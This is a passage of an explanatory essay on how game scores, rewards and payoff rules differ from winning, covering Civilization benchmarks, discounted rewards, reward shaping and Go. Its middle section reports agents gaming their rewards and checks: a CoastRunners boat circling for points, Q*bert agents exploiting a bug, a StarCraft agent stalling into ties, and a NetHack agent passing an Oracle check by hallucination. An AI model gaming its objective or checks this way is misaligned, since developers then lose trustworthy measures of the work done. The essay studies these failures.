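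Under this rule, the score is a proxy for most of the game, but it decides the winner at the turn limit. The small empire in the table needs five more turns to win. If six turns remain before the limit, it wins. If four remain, the large empire wins by 840 points to 540, plus whatever each adds in that time. The two positions are a scoreboard trap only in the first case, although the map is the same in both.

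Suppose the small empire has probability q of finishing before the limit. If no other player can win, the small empire's position is worth q and the large empire's is worth 1 − q. The 300-point lead matters only in games where the small empire runs out of time.

The best decisions also change as the turn limit approaches. With many turns left, a player close to a science victory should put everything into the space project. If the project cannot finish in time, the same player should build whatever adds points soonest. Buying cheap buildings in the last few turns just for the point each one earns is then sound play, because the highest score wins at the limit.

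Researchers often shorten games to save computation, which can have the same effect. In the 120-turn Freeciv games that Liu and colleagues used, a spaceship due to arrive on turn 130 contributes nothing to the final result. An agent trained on the final score in those games learns to accumulate points by turn 120, which may prepare it poorly for longer games.

Civilization's designers do not seem to treat the score victory as the main aim. It applies only when no one has won by another route, and the Civilization Wiki's *Victory (Civ5)* page calls the Civilization V version "a kind of stalemate" that players can switch off. Civilization VII changed what the total contains. According to Game8's *Civ 7 Score Victory Guide and How to Win*, the winner is the player with the most Legacy Path points, which come from progress along the game's victory paths. This ties the total more closely to the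 routes, but because it is still a sum, a player with moderate progress on several paths can outscore one who has almost finished a single path.

### The game against France

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes how a player can do well overall but miss a rival's progress on one route to victory. Liam Wilkinson, who builds AI tools for governments, connected language models to Civilization VI through 76 text-based tools. In one game, his agent built a trade network that dominated the map and formed alliances on every border. It had earned more than any rival and was close to a diplomatic victory.

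Meanwhile, French culture had spread into every city on the map over about a hundred turns. Tourism drives a cultural victory, and by the time the agent recognised the threat, French tourism was too well established for any peaceful response to work. On turn 305, the agent used two nuclear weapons to destroy the French city of Toulouse. France still won, but by a different route from the cultural victory that the agent had been trying to block.

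The score would have been a poor warning because it doesn't include tourism. A player has to track each rival's progress on each route to victory separately. Human players pick up some of this from the map and notifications, but Wilkinson's agent had to request anything beyond a standard four-line overview of its own score, income, research and number of cities. In another game, it built a strong science economy as India while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns, although the agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

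Stories like these cannot show how often an agent fails in this way. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) is a later study of 23 games that used the same tools. It reports the agents' scores relative to the winner's but explicitly treats them as descriptive, not as a measure of strategic competence.

### Estimating the chance of winning

Instead of choosing weights by hand, researchers can fit them to finished games, as Buro did for Othello. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark with the same name, did this for Civilization V, where the estimator must allow for several kinds of victory.

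Each game had eight players. Seven language models took part in 307 of the games, always alongside two to four players run entirely by the built-in AI of Vox Populi, a community-made modification of the game. A language model chose which victory to pursue, what to research and which social policies to adopt. It also set 34 priorities, such as offence, expansion and gold, and adjusted its attitude towards other players. The built-in AI then moved the model's units and ran its cities.

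Chen and colleagues added 194 games in which the built-in AI played every seat, and 50 in which it faced a "null" strategist that picked technologies and policies at random and kept all priorities at their default values. This brought the total to 551 games. For each turn, they recorded 23 features of every player's position, covering technology, culture, economy, growth, religion, diplomacy, war, happiness and the player's share of the total score. They trained several estimators to predict each player's chance of eventually winning, and tested each on games not used to train it.

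One estimator used only the running score, raising each player's share of the total to a power chosen to fit the data. The others ranged from logistic regression, which adds up weighted features as Buro's program did, to neural networks that compare all eight players at once.

The main measure of accuracy was AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick at random one recorded position whose player went on to win and one whose player did not. The AUC is the probability that the estimator gives the eventual winner the higher chance, with a tie counting as half:

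AUC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ P(p⁺ = p⁻),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the two estimates. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, an estimator could have a high AUC and still be badly overconfident. Chen and colleagues therefore also used log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the estimator gave to what actually happened. Lower is better.

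| Estimator | AUC | Log loss | AUC, other kind of game | Log loss, other kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all eight players | 0.500 | 0.377 | 0.500 | 0.377 |
| Running score only | 0.825 | 0.291 | 0.813 | 0.297 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.280 | 0.828 | 0.290 |
| Best neural network | 0.865 | 0.260 | 0.844 | 0.278 |

The last two columns come from a harder test, which separated games with language models from games without them.

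The score put 825 out of 1,000 such pairs in the right order, compared with 865 for the best estimator. It also achieved almost three-quarters of that estimator's improvement in log loss over a forecast of equal chances. These error rates can't be compared with the trap rates from Freeciv, because a pair here can come from very different stages of a game.

But when Chen and colleagues separated the games by type of victory, the score predicted the outcome well late in the game only for Domination, or victory by conquest. This makes sense because a conqueror takes cities, people and land from other players and gains the points that go with them. Players who win by science, culture or diplomacy often do not lead on score. A benchmark that ranked players by score would therefore favour conquerors, and this bias would not be visible in an overall AUC of 0.825.

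### Winners who had not been ahead

Chen and colleagues summarised a whole game by averaging each player's estimated chances over every turn, giving later turns more weight, and comparing the result with the strongest player's. The winner of the game did not always score highest on this measure.

Suppose one player's estimated chances of winning are 5% a quarter of the way through a game, 5% at halfway, 10% at three-quarters and 70% at the end. A rival's chances at the same points are 50%, 60%, 60% and 20%. With weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the first player averages 32.5% and the rival 43%. If the first player then wins, the average has ranked a losing player above the winner.

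Something like this happened in 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), and Chen and colleagues corrected the summary in those games to agree with the actual result. The estimator was not necessarily wrong each time. A player may have been behind for most of the game before an unexpected science victory, and a player given a 10% chance should win one time in ten. But the correction means that a player's standing reflects who won, including any luck near the end, as well as how promising its positions were.

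The correction made little difference to the final ranking of strategists. Without it, the top ten stayed the same and a few neighbours lower down swapped places. Mistakes about individual games can matter less when a ranking combines hundreds of games.

### How the language models compared

Chen and colleagues converted the standings into ratings using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to infer strength from comparisons, and set the built-in AI at 1500. They tested each language model in a "simple" arrangement, where it read a full report on the game, and a "briefed" one, where a weaker model summarised the details about cities, armies and events.

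No language model consistently beat the built-in AI. Four setups were statistically tied with it: Kimi-K2.5 (1503), Qwen-3.5 (1496) and MiniMax-M2.5 (1491) with briefings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1497) without them. All the language models did better than the null strategist (1339). These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the comparison does not show how the best current models would do.

Briefings raised Kimi's rating by 67 points and Qwen's by 75 but lowered Sonnet's by 99. Sonnet played only 28 games in each arrangement, and some ratings took 50 to 60 games to settle. Qwen's rating without briefings started at about 1550 and later fell to around 1425.

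The models pursued different kinds of victory, which results alone do not show. Sonnet pursued a science victory 65% of the time without briefings and 78% with them. GPT-OSS-120B with briefings spent 52% of its time on diplomacy, while MiniMax divided most of its time between culture and conquest. How a model switched between aims was similar with and without briefings (average correlation 0.76), but differed widely from one model to another (0.07).

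Most of the language models changed their main aim two to six times per game, compared with nearly 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually did so when their estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the average in an eight-player game. This suggests they changed plans in response to trouble and rarely to exploit an opportunity. Chen and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the models were more persistent than the built-in AI.

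Some preferences seemed not to match the models' strengths. MiniMax without briefings mostly pursued culture but had its best rating in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy. But there were only 15 of those games, and it may have chosen diplomacy when its position already favoured that route. Sonnet's fixation on science did more obvious harm, because both versions of Sonnet usually played in the same game and lowered each other's chances by competing for the same victory.

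### Whether the estimator can replace the score

A learned estimate handles several routes to winning better than a fixed sum does, but it still depends on the score, because the player's share of the total score is an important input. In the logistic regression, a share one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.7, with the other features held fixed. The neural network that Chen and colleagues chose for their main results also relied heavily on the score. If a developer trained an agent to raise this estimate, the agent might still be rewarded for gaining points in easy ways.

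Even an accurate predictor of wins can be a bad reward for training an agent. In the logistic regression, producing a larger share of the world's science slightly lowers the predicted chance of winning when the other features are held fixed. Chen and colleagues attribute hard-to-interpret results like this to overlap between features, since technology already appears elsewhere in the formula. The negative weight does no harm when the estimator ranks positions from ordinary games, but an agent trained with the estimator as its reward could learn to cut research. The neural networks have no single weight to inspect, so a similar fault would be harder to find.

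The estimator is weak at judging war. Chen and colleagues tested which inputs the main network used by swapping one group of features at a time between different turns and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Swapping the features about armies and wars made the predictions only slightly worse, even in games that ended in conquest. One reason is probably that the score already includes much of what a successful war brings. Another is that the estimator reads each turn in isolation. An army that has just taken three cities and one that has just lost three can look the same in a single turn's figures, although their prospects differ.

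Chen and colleagues point out that different estimators ranked the strategists similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.925. This agreement makes it unlikely that the rankings depend on a quirk of one neural network. It is weaker evidence that the rankings are correct, because all the estimators learned from the same games and used the score, and one used only the score.

The estimates also depend on who was playing. In the harder test, which separated the two kinds of game, the best network's log loss rose from 0.260 to 0.278, while the log loss for the score alone rose only from 0.291 to 0.297. The network's advantage therefore shrank by over a third, from 0.031 to 0.019. Even this test was fairly mild, because the built-in AI handled the tactics in all 551 games and every game used the same type of map. The estimator has learned how often a position wins when Vox Populi's AI commands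 the troops, and a player who fights wars better than that AI could have much better prospects from the same position.

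## How agents collect points instead of playing the game

Misleading points are most harmful when an agent can collect them without limit, because the agent may then have no reason to finish the game.

Most reinforcement learning discounts the future, so a point counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. With a discount of γ per step, the agent tries to maximise

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …,

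where r_t is the reward t steps from now. With γ = 1 this is the plain sum of rewards from the first section. A value below 1 keeps the total finite in games that have no fixed end.

Imagine a boat race in which the agent can finish 20 steps from now and collect a bonus of 100 points. It can also circle a few targets that keep reappearing, which pays 10 points every 5 steps. With γ = 0.99, the two plans are worth

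finish = 100 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82,

loop = 10 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 10 × 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 194.

Putting off the finish is better than finishing at once. One lap before finishing raises the total from 82 to 87, and every further lap raises it again, so the best policy never finishes. In general, if the bonus is B and lies n steps away, and the loop pays p every k steps, finishing is better only when

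Bγⁿ > pγᵏ / (1 − γᵏ).

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Loop | Finish | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 194 | 82 | Loop |
| Bonus of 250 instead of 100 | 194 | 204 | Finish |
| Loop pays 4 points instead of 10 | 78 | 82 | Finish |
| Finish 5 steps away instead of 20 | 194 | 95 | Loop |
| Discount of 0.999 | 1,994 | 98 | Loop |
| Discount of 0.95 | 34.2 | 35.8 | Finish |
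| Discount of 0.90 | 14.4 | 12.2 | Loop |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent switches from looping to finishing if the bonus exceeds 237 points or the loop yields less than about 4.2 points a lap. Moving the finish closer never causes the switch. Even at the finish line, the agent would turn back, because an immediate bonus is worth only 100 points, less than the loop.

Finishing is worth more to the agent than looping only when the discount factor is between about 0.925 and 0.960. A more far-sighted agent loops because it values hundreds of future laps, and a more short-sighted one loops because the finishing bonus is too far away to matter. A developer who changed the discount factor for technical reasons could therefore start or stop the looping by accident.

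A learning agent does not work out these sums in advance. Many methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total that follows action a in position s. After each step they move the estimate towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. An untrained boat steers almost at random, and it will probably hit a target long before it completes a course. The estimate for the action that hits the target then rises towards 10. Once that value has spread back round the loop, the same action looks worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5, then 28.6, and eventually 204. The finish bonus cannot enter the estimates until the boat has crossed the line at least once, and by then the agent may be circling most of the time.

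A time limit does not stop the looping either. If the race ends after 100 steps and the agent can see the clock, its best plan is to circle for 80 steps and use the last 20 to finish the course, because circling for those 20 steps would earn only 40 points, less than it gets for finishing.

### CoastRunners and Q*bert

The best-known real case has the same structure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, hit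 other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players', so a benchmark that ranked players by score would have placed it above people who finished the race.

Two years later, agents for the arcade game Q*bert found a way to gain points by losing lives, and also found a bug. In Q*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained the agents with an evolution strategy, a method that needs no reward for individual steps. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each play a game, and combined the changes from the 50 copies with the highest final scores. The program applied no discount, so points late in a game counted as much as early ones.

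One of the resulting players collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform and lost a life. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned the life back. The player then repeated the cycle.

Another player completed the first level and then jumped about, seemingly at random. The game stayed on that level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. The best previous score was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories.

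The bug can also make an average score misleading. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and in 22 of them it failed to trigger the bug and scored low. The best of their three training runs on Q*bert averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, but almost no single game ended near that average. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

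Neither player's score is evidence that evolution strategies learn to get through the levels of Q*bert, though a reader would normally take a record score that way. An arcade player who wants a high score might still be proud of the trick with the enemy.

### What score clipping does to the objective

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their players on unaltered scores, which they thought explained some of the players' habits. Two of the players pursued large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main task. In Space Invaders, the best player hit the mother ship, a valuable target that occasionally crosses the top of the screen, every time it appeared. In Alien, the player picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear to kill them for points, but it could not tell when the invincibility ended.

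Score clipping, which DeepMind used in training its 2013 Atari agents, removes the pull of large prizes by replacing the objective. Instead of discounted points, the agent maximises

G_clipped = sign(r₀) + γ sign(r₁) + γ² sign(r₂) + …,

where sign(r) is +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The agent now counts how often it scores and ignores how much.

Suppose an agent has ten steps in which it can either take one prize of 200 points or pick up five prizes of 10 points each. Ignoring the discount, the large prize is worth more on the real score, 200 points to 50. If each reward is clipped to at most 1, the five small prizes are worth more, 5 points to 1. Clipping discards useful information when a game's designers used large prizes to mark what matters, but it can help when the large prizes are distractions. It has no effect in Pong, where every point is worth 1.

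Clipping strengthens the incentive to loop in the boat race instead of finishing it. A lap and the finish now each earn 1 point, so the loop is worth 19.4 and the finish 0.82. The ratio between them grows from about 2.4 to about 24. A developer can no longer fix this by raising the finish bonus, because a bonus of a million points also counts as 1.

### StarCraft II with two different rewards

Rewarding only the result is the obvious way to keep an agent from pursuing points instead of winning. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) tried both kinds of reward in *StarCraft II*, the paper that introduced the game of that name as a research environment. In this war game, players gather resources, build an army and win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. The researchers said the reward they cared about was the result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The other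 reward was the change in the "Blizzard score", named after the game's developer. Human players see this score only when the game ends, but the environment makes it available throughout.

The score adds up a player's unspent resources, completed research, and the units and buildings that are alive or under construction. Spending resources on a unit moves value from one part of the sum to another, so the total stays the same. In effect,

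change in score = resources gathered − value of units and buildings lost.

Neither term rewards harming the opponent, so destroying an enemy base adds no points, and the player loses points for every soldier killed in the attack. An attack can still raise the score indirectly, for instance by protecting the player's own mines, but an agent would have to discover that long chain of consequences for itself.

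Vinyals and colleagues trained three kinds of neural network with each reward against the easiest built-in opponent. They ran 100 experiments of 600 million steps for each method, using different settings. No agent learned to win a single game.

Most of the agents trained on the full game's score settled on a source of points that was easy to find, leaving their first workers mining and building nothing else. More workers would have gathered more resources and earned a higher score. The same weakness appeared in a small practice game that rewarded only gathering. The best agents there averaged 3,978 points, against 6,880 for a DeepMind game tester and 7,566 for a professional player, and only the best network of one type learned to build extra workers.

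The most successful agent trained on results played a faction that can lift its buildings into the air. It moved them out of the enemy's reach until the researchers' 30-minute time limit ended the game in a tie. The agent's reward was higher for a tie than for a loss, so it had learned a useful way to increase its reward without learning to fight.

Since every agent failed, the experiment cannot show which reward is better, but it does show that a frequent reward can leave an agent stuck just as a rare one can. A later study, *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), used agents that could win and found that the Blizzard score did not always rise and fall with the win rate, especially against weak opponents. An agent could miss the best moment to attack while it was improving its score. Rewarding only wins and losses worked about as well as a hand-designed reward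 against easy opponents, but did relatively poorly against a hard one, where a beginner rarely wins.

### What the NetHack score counts

NetHack, first released in 1987, combines these problems in a much longer dungeon game. A player wins by descending through more than 50 randomly generated levels, taking the Amulet of Yendor and carrying it back to the surface. Players call this "ascension". A win can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and death is permanent.

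NetHack's score gives points for killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and items, going deeper and ascending. Near the surface, each new level adds just 50 points, so a player can earn more by staying on the upper levels and fighting the monsters that appear. The score is also not very informative about players who win. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) point out in *BALROG* that winning scores range from a few hundred thousand to several million.

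The 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, ranked entries by how often they won the game and broke ties by median score. No entry won a game, so the median score decided the order, and a hand-written program called AutoAscend came first. Using the median limited the distortion from exploits that work in only a minority of games. In the Q*bert tests, for example, 22 of 30 games scored low, so the bug would not have affected the median. The median offers no protection against an agent that collects easy points in every game.

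Paglieri and colleagues wanted a measure of progress for BALROG, a set of six games for testing language models. They took a large collection of games by human players and worked out how often a player who had reached a given dungeon level went on to win. They did the same for experience levels, which a character gains mainly by killing monsters. An agent's progression is the higher of the two figures,

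progression = max[ P(win | dungeon level reached), P(win | experience level reached) ],

with the start of the game set to 0% and ascension to 100%. The best model at the benchmark's launch, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57% according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page on the project's website. The best single game, by another model, ended on the third dungeon level.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on the change in score and reported all three measures. Some agents chose single key presses, while others chose from 78 ready-made skills, which are short programs for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. The table shows average results before and after training.

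| Model and controls | Score | Deepest level | Progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, key presses | 22 → 203 | 1.08 → 1.46 | 0.12% → 1.54% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, key presses | 36 → 335 | 1.17 → 1.54 | 0.29% → 1.94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, skills | 178 → 550 | 2.48 → 4.85 | 1.59% → 3.45% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, skills | 216 → 675 | 2.45 → 5.51 | 1.49% → 4.36% |

With key presses, Qwen's score rose ninefold while its average depth grew by about a third of a level. At 50 points a level, the extra depth accounts for only about 19 of the 299 points it gained. The rest must have come from what it did near the surface. Before any training, Qwen with skills scored lower (216) but went deeper (2.45 levels).

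The same reward worked far better for agents with skills. Their scores roughly tripled, and they descended about twice as deep. They could explore a whole level with one decision, so the points for descending were easy to get. The harm a flawed score does in training depends partly on which points the agent can get at first.

Progression also has weaknesses. The trained key-press version of Qwen scored higher on it (1.94%) than the untrained version with skills (1.49%), despite not going as deep. This is probably because progression takes the higher of two figures, one of which depends on experience level, so an agent can raise it by fighting near the surface.

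The probabilities also come from people who were trying to win. A person on the tenth level has usually gathered the armour and supplies to survive there. An agent that ran straight down the stairs would get the same credit with almost no chance of winning. Training agents on progression might well teach them to do this. Progression also measures little of the last part of the game, because the player has already been to the deepest levels and is carrying the Amulet upwards.

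Agents can also game tasks that have a single concrete goal. In another NetHack task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character who lives partway down the dungeon. In 2024, researchers tested Motif, a method that trains an agent using a language model's judgments of progress. Their agent succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of unexpected AI behaviour, the agent had learned to make its character hallucinate, which changes how monsters look in NetHack. The success check looked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the agent, so the agent could pass by standing next to another monster that looked like the Oracle.

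AI agents progressed much further in NetHack during 2026. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best progression in any game on BALROG's public leaderboard was 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra. That agent saw its last 16 observations and had no tools. Fox and colleagues gave coding agents a searchable log of everything that had happened, and the best first game reached 25.66%. When agents played five games in a row and kept the log, the best game reached 40.8%. All five games used the same random seed, so part of this gain may come from knowing the dungeon rather than playing better.

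On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on a public server, playing a dwarven Valkyrie for 37,140 turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). As far as Kenny could tell, this was the first win by a language-model agent. It was the model's third attempt, and the model had written its own supporting software and could consult the game's source code. In November, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that their software-testing company, Antithesis, had also won the game.

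The winning model had reached only 20.61% on the leaderboard, where it had 16 observations and no tools. The leaderboard score therefore reflected this setup as well as the model, and was far below what the model could do in NetHack.

### Intermediate rewards that nobody can farm

Developers who reward only victory still face the difficulty the StarCraft agents had. Reward shaping can help, and *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which intermediate rewards can be added without changing the optimal policy.

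Give every position s a number Φ(s), its potential. This could be a rough guess at how good the position is, such as how far the boat has travelled along the course. For each move from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the original reward. The theorem states that the best policies under the new reward are exactly the best policies under the old one, whatever Φ is. It assumes that Φ stays within fixed bounds if play can go on for ever with γ below 1, and that Φ is 0 at the end of any game that ends.

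The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a game passes through positions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})].

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), which cancel. The same happens to every term between the first and the last, so the sum telescopes to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the game ends at s_T, then Φ(s_T) is 0. If play never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 as T grows. Either way only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total after taking action a in position s and then following some policy. For every policy,

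Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a position, so the best action and the gaps in value between actions stay the same.

Suppose the original reward in the boat race is only the 100-point bonus, and Φ measures progress along the course and is 50 at the agent's current position. Before shaping, finishing is worth 82 and circling is worth 0. After shaping, finishing is worth 82 − 50 = 32 and circling is worth −50, so finishing is still worth 82 more. A five-step lap earns 50 × 0.99⁵ − 50 ≈ −2.5 in shaping rewards, because the agent loses what it gained by moving forwards when it returns to the same place.

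A developer could even keep rewarding the agent for hitting targets. Suppose the potential Φ is 10 while a target is down and 0 while it is standing. The agent then earns 9.9 points for hitting the target, loses 0.1 for each step it stays down, and loses 10 when it reappears. With discounting, these add up to exactly zero. The ordinary CoastRunners score adds points for the hit but deducts none when the target reappears, so the agent can keep gaining points by hitting the same targets. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind (2020), similarly describe the targets as a shaping reward that was not based on a potential and so changed the best policy.

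*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding potential-based bonuses is the only change to the rewards that is safe in every game. Any other kind of bonus makes a worse policy look best in at least one game. A developer who knows a game's rules may still be able to show that a particular bonus is harmless there.

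Although Φ cannot change which policy is best, it can make that policy much easier to find. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or from a list of subgoals. The ideal potential is the value of each position under best play. With this potential, the best action in every position has a shaped value of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent no longer has to look beyond its next move. Liu and colleagues trained their Freeciv judge in an attempt to learn a potential of this kind.

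### Where the theorem stops helping

The theorem describes the best policy, and an agent with limited training may never find it. A bad potential can lead an untrained agent in the wrong direction for a long time, for example by rewarding each step towards a finish that lies behind a wall.

Small details of a training program can also break the guarantee. If practice games stop after a fixed number of steps and the program does not set the final potential to 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total reward, and the agent has a reason to end in a position with high potential whether or not that helps it win. Clipping rewards after adding the shaping rewards can also break the guarantee. Suppose the potential rises by 1 on each of five steps and then falls by 5 in a single step. Ignoring the discount, the shaping rewards for this circuit add up to 0. If the program clips rewards to between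 −1 and 1, the fall subtracts only 1, so the agent gains 4 points each time it repeats the circuit.

The most serious limit of shaping is that it preserves the original objective even when that objective is wrong. If the developer uses the game's own score as the original reward and adds the progress potential to it, circling is worth 194 − 50 = 144 and finishing is worth 82 − 50 = 32, so the boat still never finishes. The theorem guarantees that finishing remains the best strategy only if the developer has already made the race the objective and treats the targets as a hint.

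The same holds for NetHack. A potential based on dungeon depth might have helped the key-press agents find the stairs sooner. But as long as the underlying reward was the score, the best policy would still have been the one that scored most. A player who could safely score more by fighting on than by leaving with the Amulet would have had no reason to leave.

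## How the payoff rule changes what good play is

One could object to calling this a failure. If the score is the game's stated aim, a player who stays in the dungeon to earn more points is playing well rather than gaming the specification. On this view, critics are blaming the agent for ignoring an aim that they substituted for the game's.

What counts as good play depends on the payoff rule, which turns final positions into the numbers players try to maximise. In some games, that rule is the score. Classic Tetris, for example, never ends in a win, so the final score is the only outcome, and an agent that finds an odd-looking way to score more has found a better strategy.

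But the objection holds only for the number that the payoff rule uses, at the moment when the rule applies, so a running score in the middle of a game is still only a guide to the final score.

The objection also fails where somebody chose the score as a stand-in for something else, as OpenAI did when it used CoastRunners to measure racing. One way to recognise a stand-in is to ask whether the score or the intended goal would count if a player did well on one and badly on the other. In the NetHack Challenge, a single low-scoring win would have beaten any number of points without a win.

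Play that exploits a bug is harder to judge. Q*bert awarded points to an agent that used one, though the game's designers can hardly have intended this. Whether that was good play depends on whether the code or the designers' intention defines the game.

The payoff rule can change the right move even when the position and the opponent stay the same. In the game with workshops, suppose the opponent always sells and so finishes with 5 points. The Hedger's plan wins every time, by 6 points to 5. The Builder's plan loses one game in ten, to the flood, but averages 8.5 points. Opening with two builds is therefore a mistake if only winning counts, but it is the best opening if each player keeps the points as prize money.

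### Winning and winning by more in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and each scores the points they occupy or surround. The second player usually receives 7.5 extra points to make up for moving second. Whoever has more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's founder, explaining that the program "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" and not its margin. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, wrote that AlphaGo had let Ke Jie get that close.

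The two aims can recommend different moves. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point. Another tries to capture a large group of stones. It wins by 20.5 points 40% of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5. The average margins are

0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the quiet move,

0.4 × 20.5 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 7.3 for the attempted capture.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes positions where the expected margin is positive but the chance of winning is below 50%. In such a position, a player who maximises the margin should attack, and will usually lose.

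Caution does not fully explain AlphaGo's play, because programs of its type also give up points when keeping them would be safe. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why. Their Go program, also called SAI, models the chance of winning as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βm)),

where m is the expected final margin and β is larger when the outcome is more settled. Take β = 1. In a level position, a move that wastes 3 points cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 5%. In a position with a 10-point lead, the same waste cuts it from 99.995% to 99.91%. A program that estimates its chances by sampling future moves can easily miss a difference that small, so it has almost no reason to prefer the better move.

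Morandin and colleagues also measured how often this happens. They had Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's method, play 200 games on a small 9×9 board against a weak version of SAI. A strong version of SAI, set to aim for high scores, played 200 games against the same opponent. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They found that 18 of SAI's wins had no wasteful moves, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI's average winning margin was 16.0 points, and Leela Zero's was 6.3.

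Leela Zero had nevertheless won all 200 of its games, and SAI had won 194. The amateurs' judgements were correct for a player who wants points, but under the rules of Go, a move that wastes three points doesn't change the result if the win remains certain.

Pursuing points can make a program win less often. SAI has a setting that values a position by its average chance of winning across a range of imaginary handicaps, from none up to the handicap that would make the position even. At the extreme setting, the program always assumes an even position and tries to gain every point it can. The table shows the average results of three strong versions of SAI, playing first against a weak one.

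| How SAI valued positions | Games won | Average margin when it won |
|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of winning | 97.2% | 17.4 |
| Average over handicaps | 89.7% | 27.2 |
| Average over handicaps, but only when ahead | 96.2% | 34.7 |
| Always as if the position were even | 60.2% | 28.0 |

Limiting the change to positions where SAI was ahead doubled the margin but lost about one more game in a hundred. When a player is behind, the imaginary handicap becomes a bonus that makes the game look even, which weakens the incentive to take risks that might win it.

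### Training on the margin

A developer could go further and train a program on the margin alone. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) predicted that this would produce weaker play, because a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a likely win by half a point. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea by altering Leela Zero to predict the final margin on a 9×9 board and training it on 1.4 million games against itself.

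The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early, well short of the strongest versions of SAI. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, although it had a clear advantage in several. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of accepting a narrow win, and lost as a result. This was a single training run, and some of the weakness may come from other choices in the set-up.

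The result was the opposite in Carcassonne, a board game in which players lay tiles and claim the features they form. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compared two versions of a program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations. One version counted each simulated game as a win, draw or loss, and the other used the difference in points. The points version won 48 of 50 games moving second and 45 of 50 moving first.

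Winning was the payoff in both studies, so good play meant the same thing in each. Their results show that the best measure to use in search or training depends on the game and the method. In Carcassonne, the program ran only 400 simulations, and the difference in points probably provided more information about each move than wins and losses did.

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, combines the two aims. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives its payoff for a game that ends with margin x as

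u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b).

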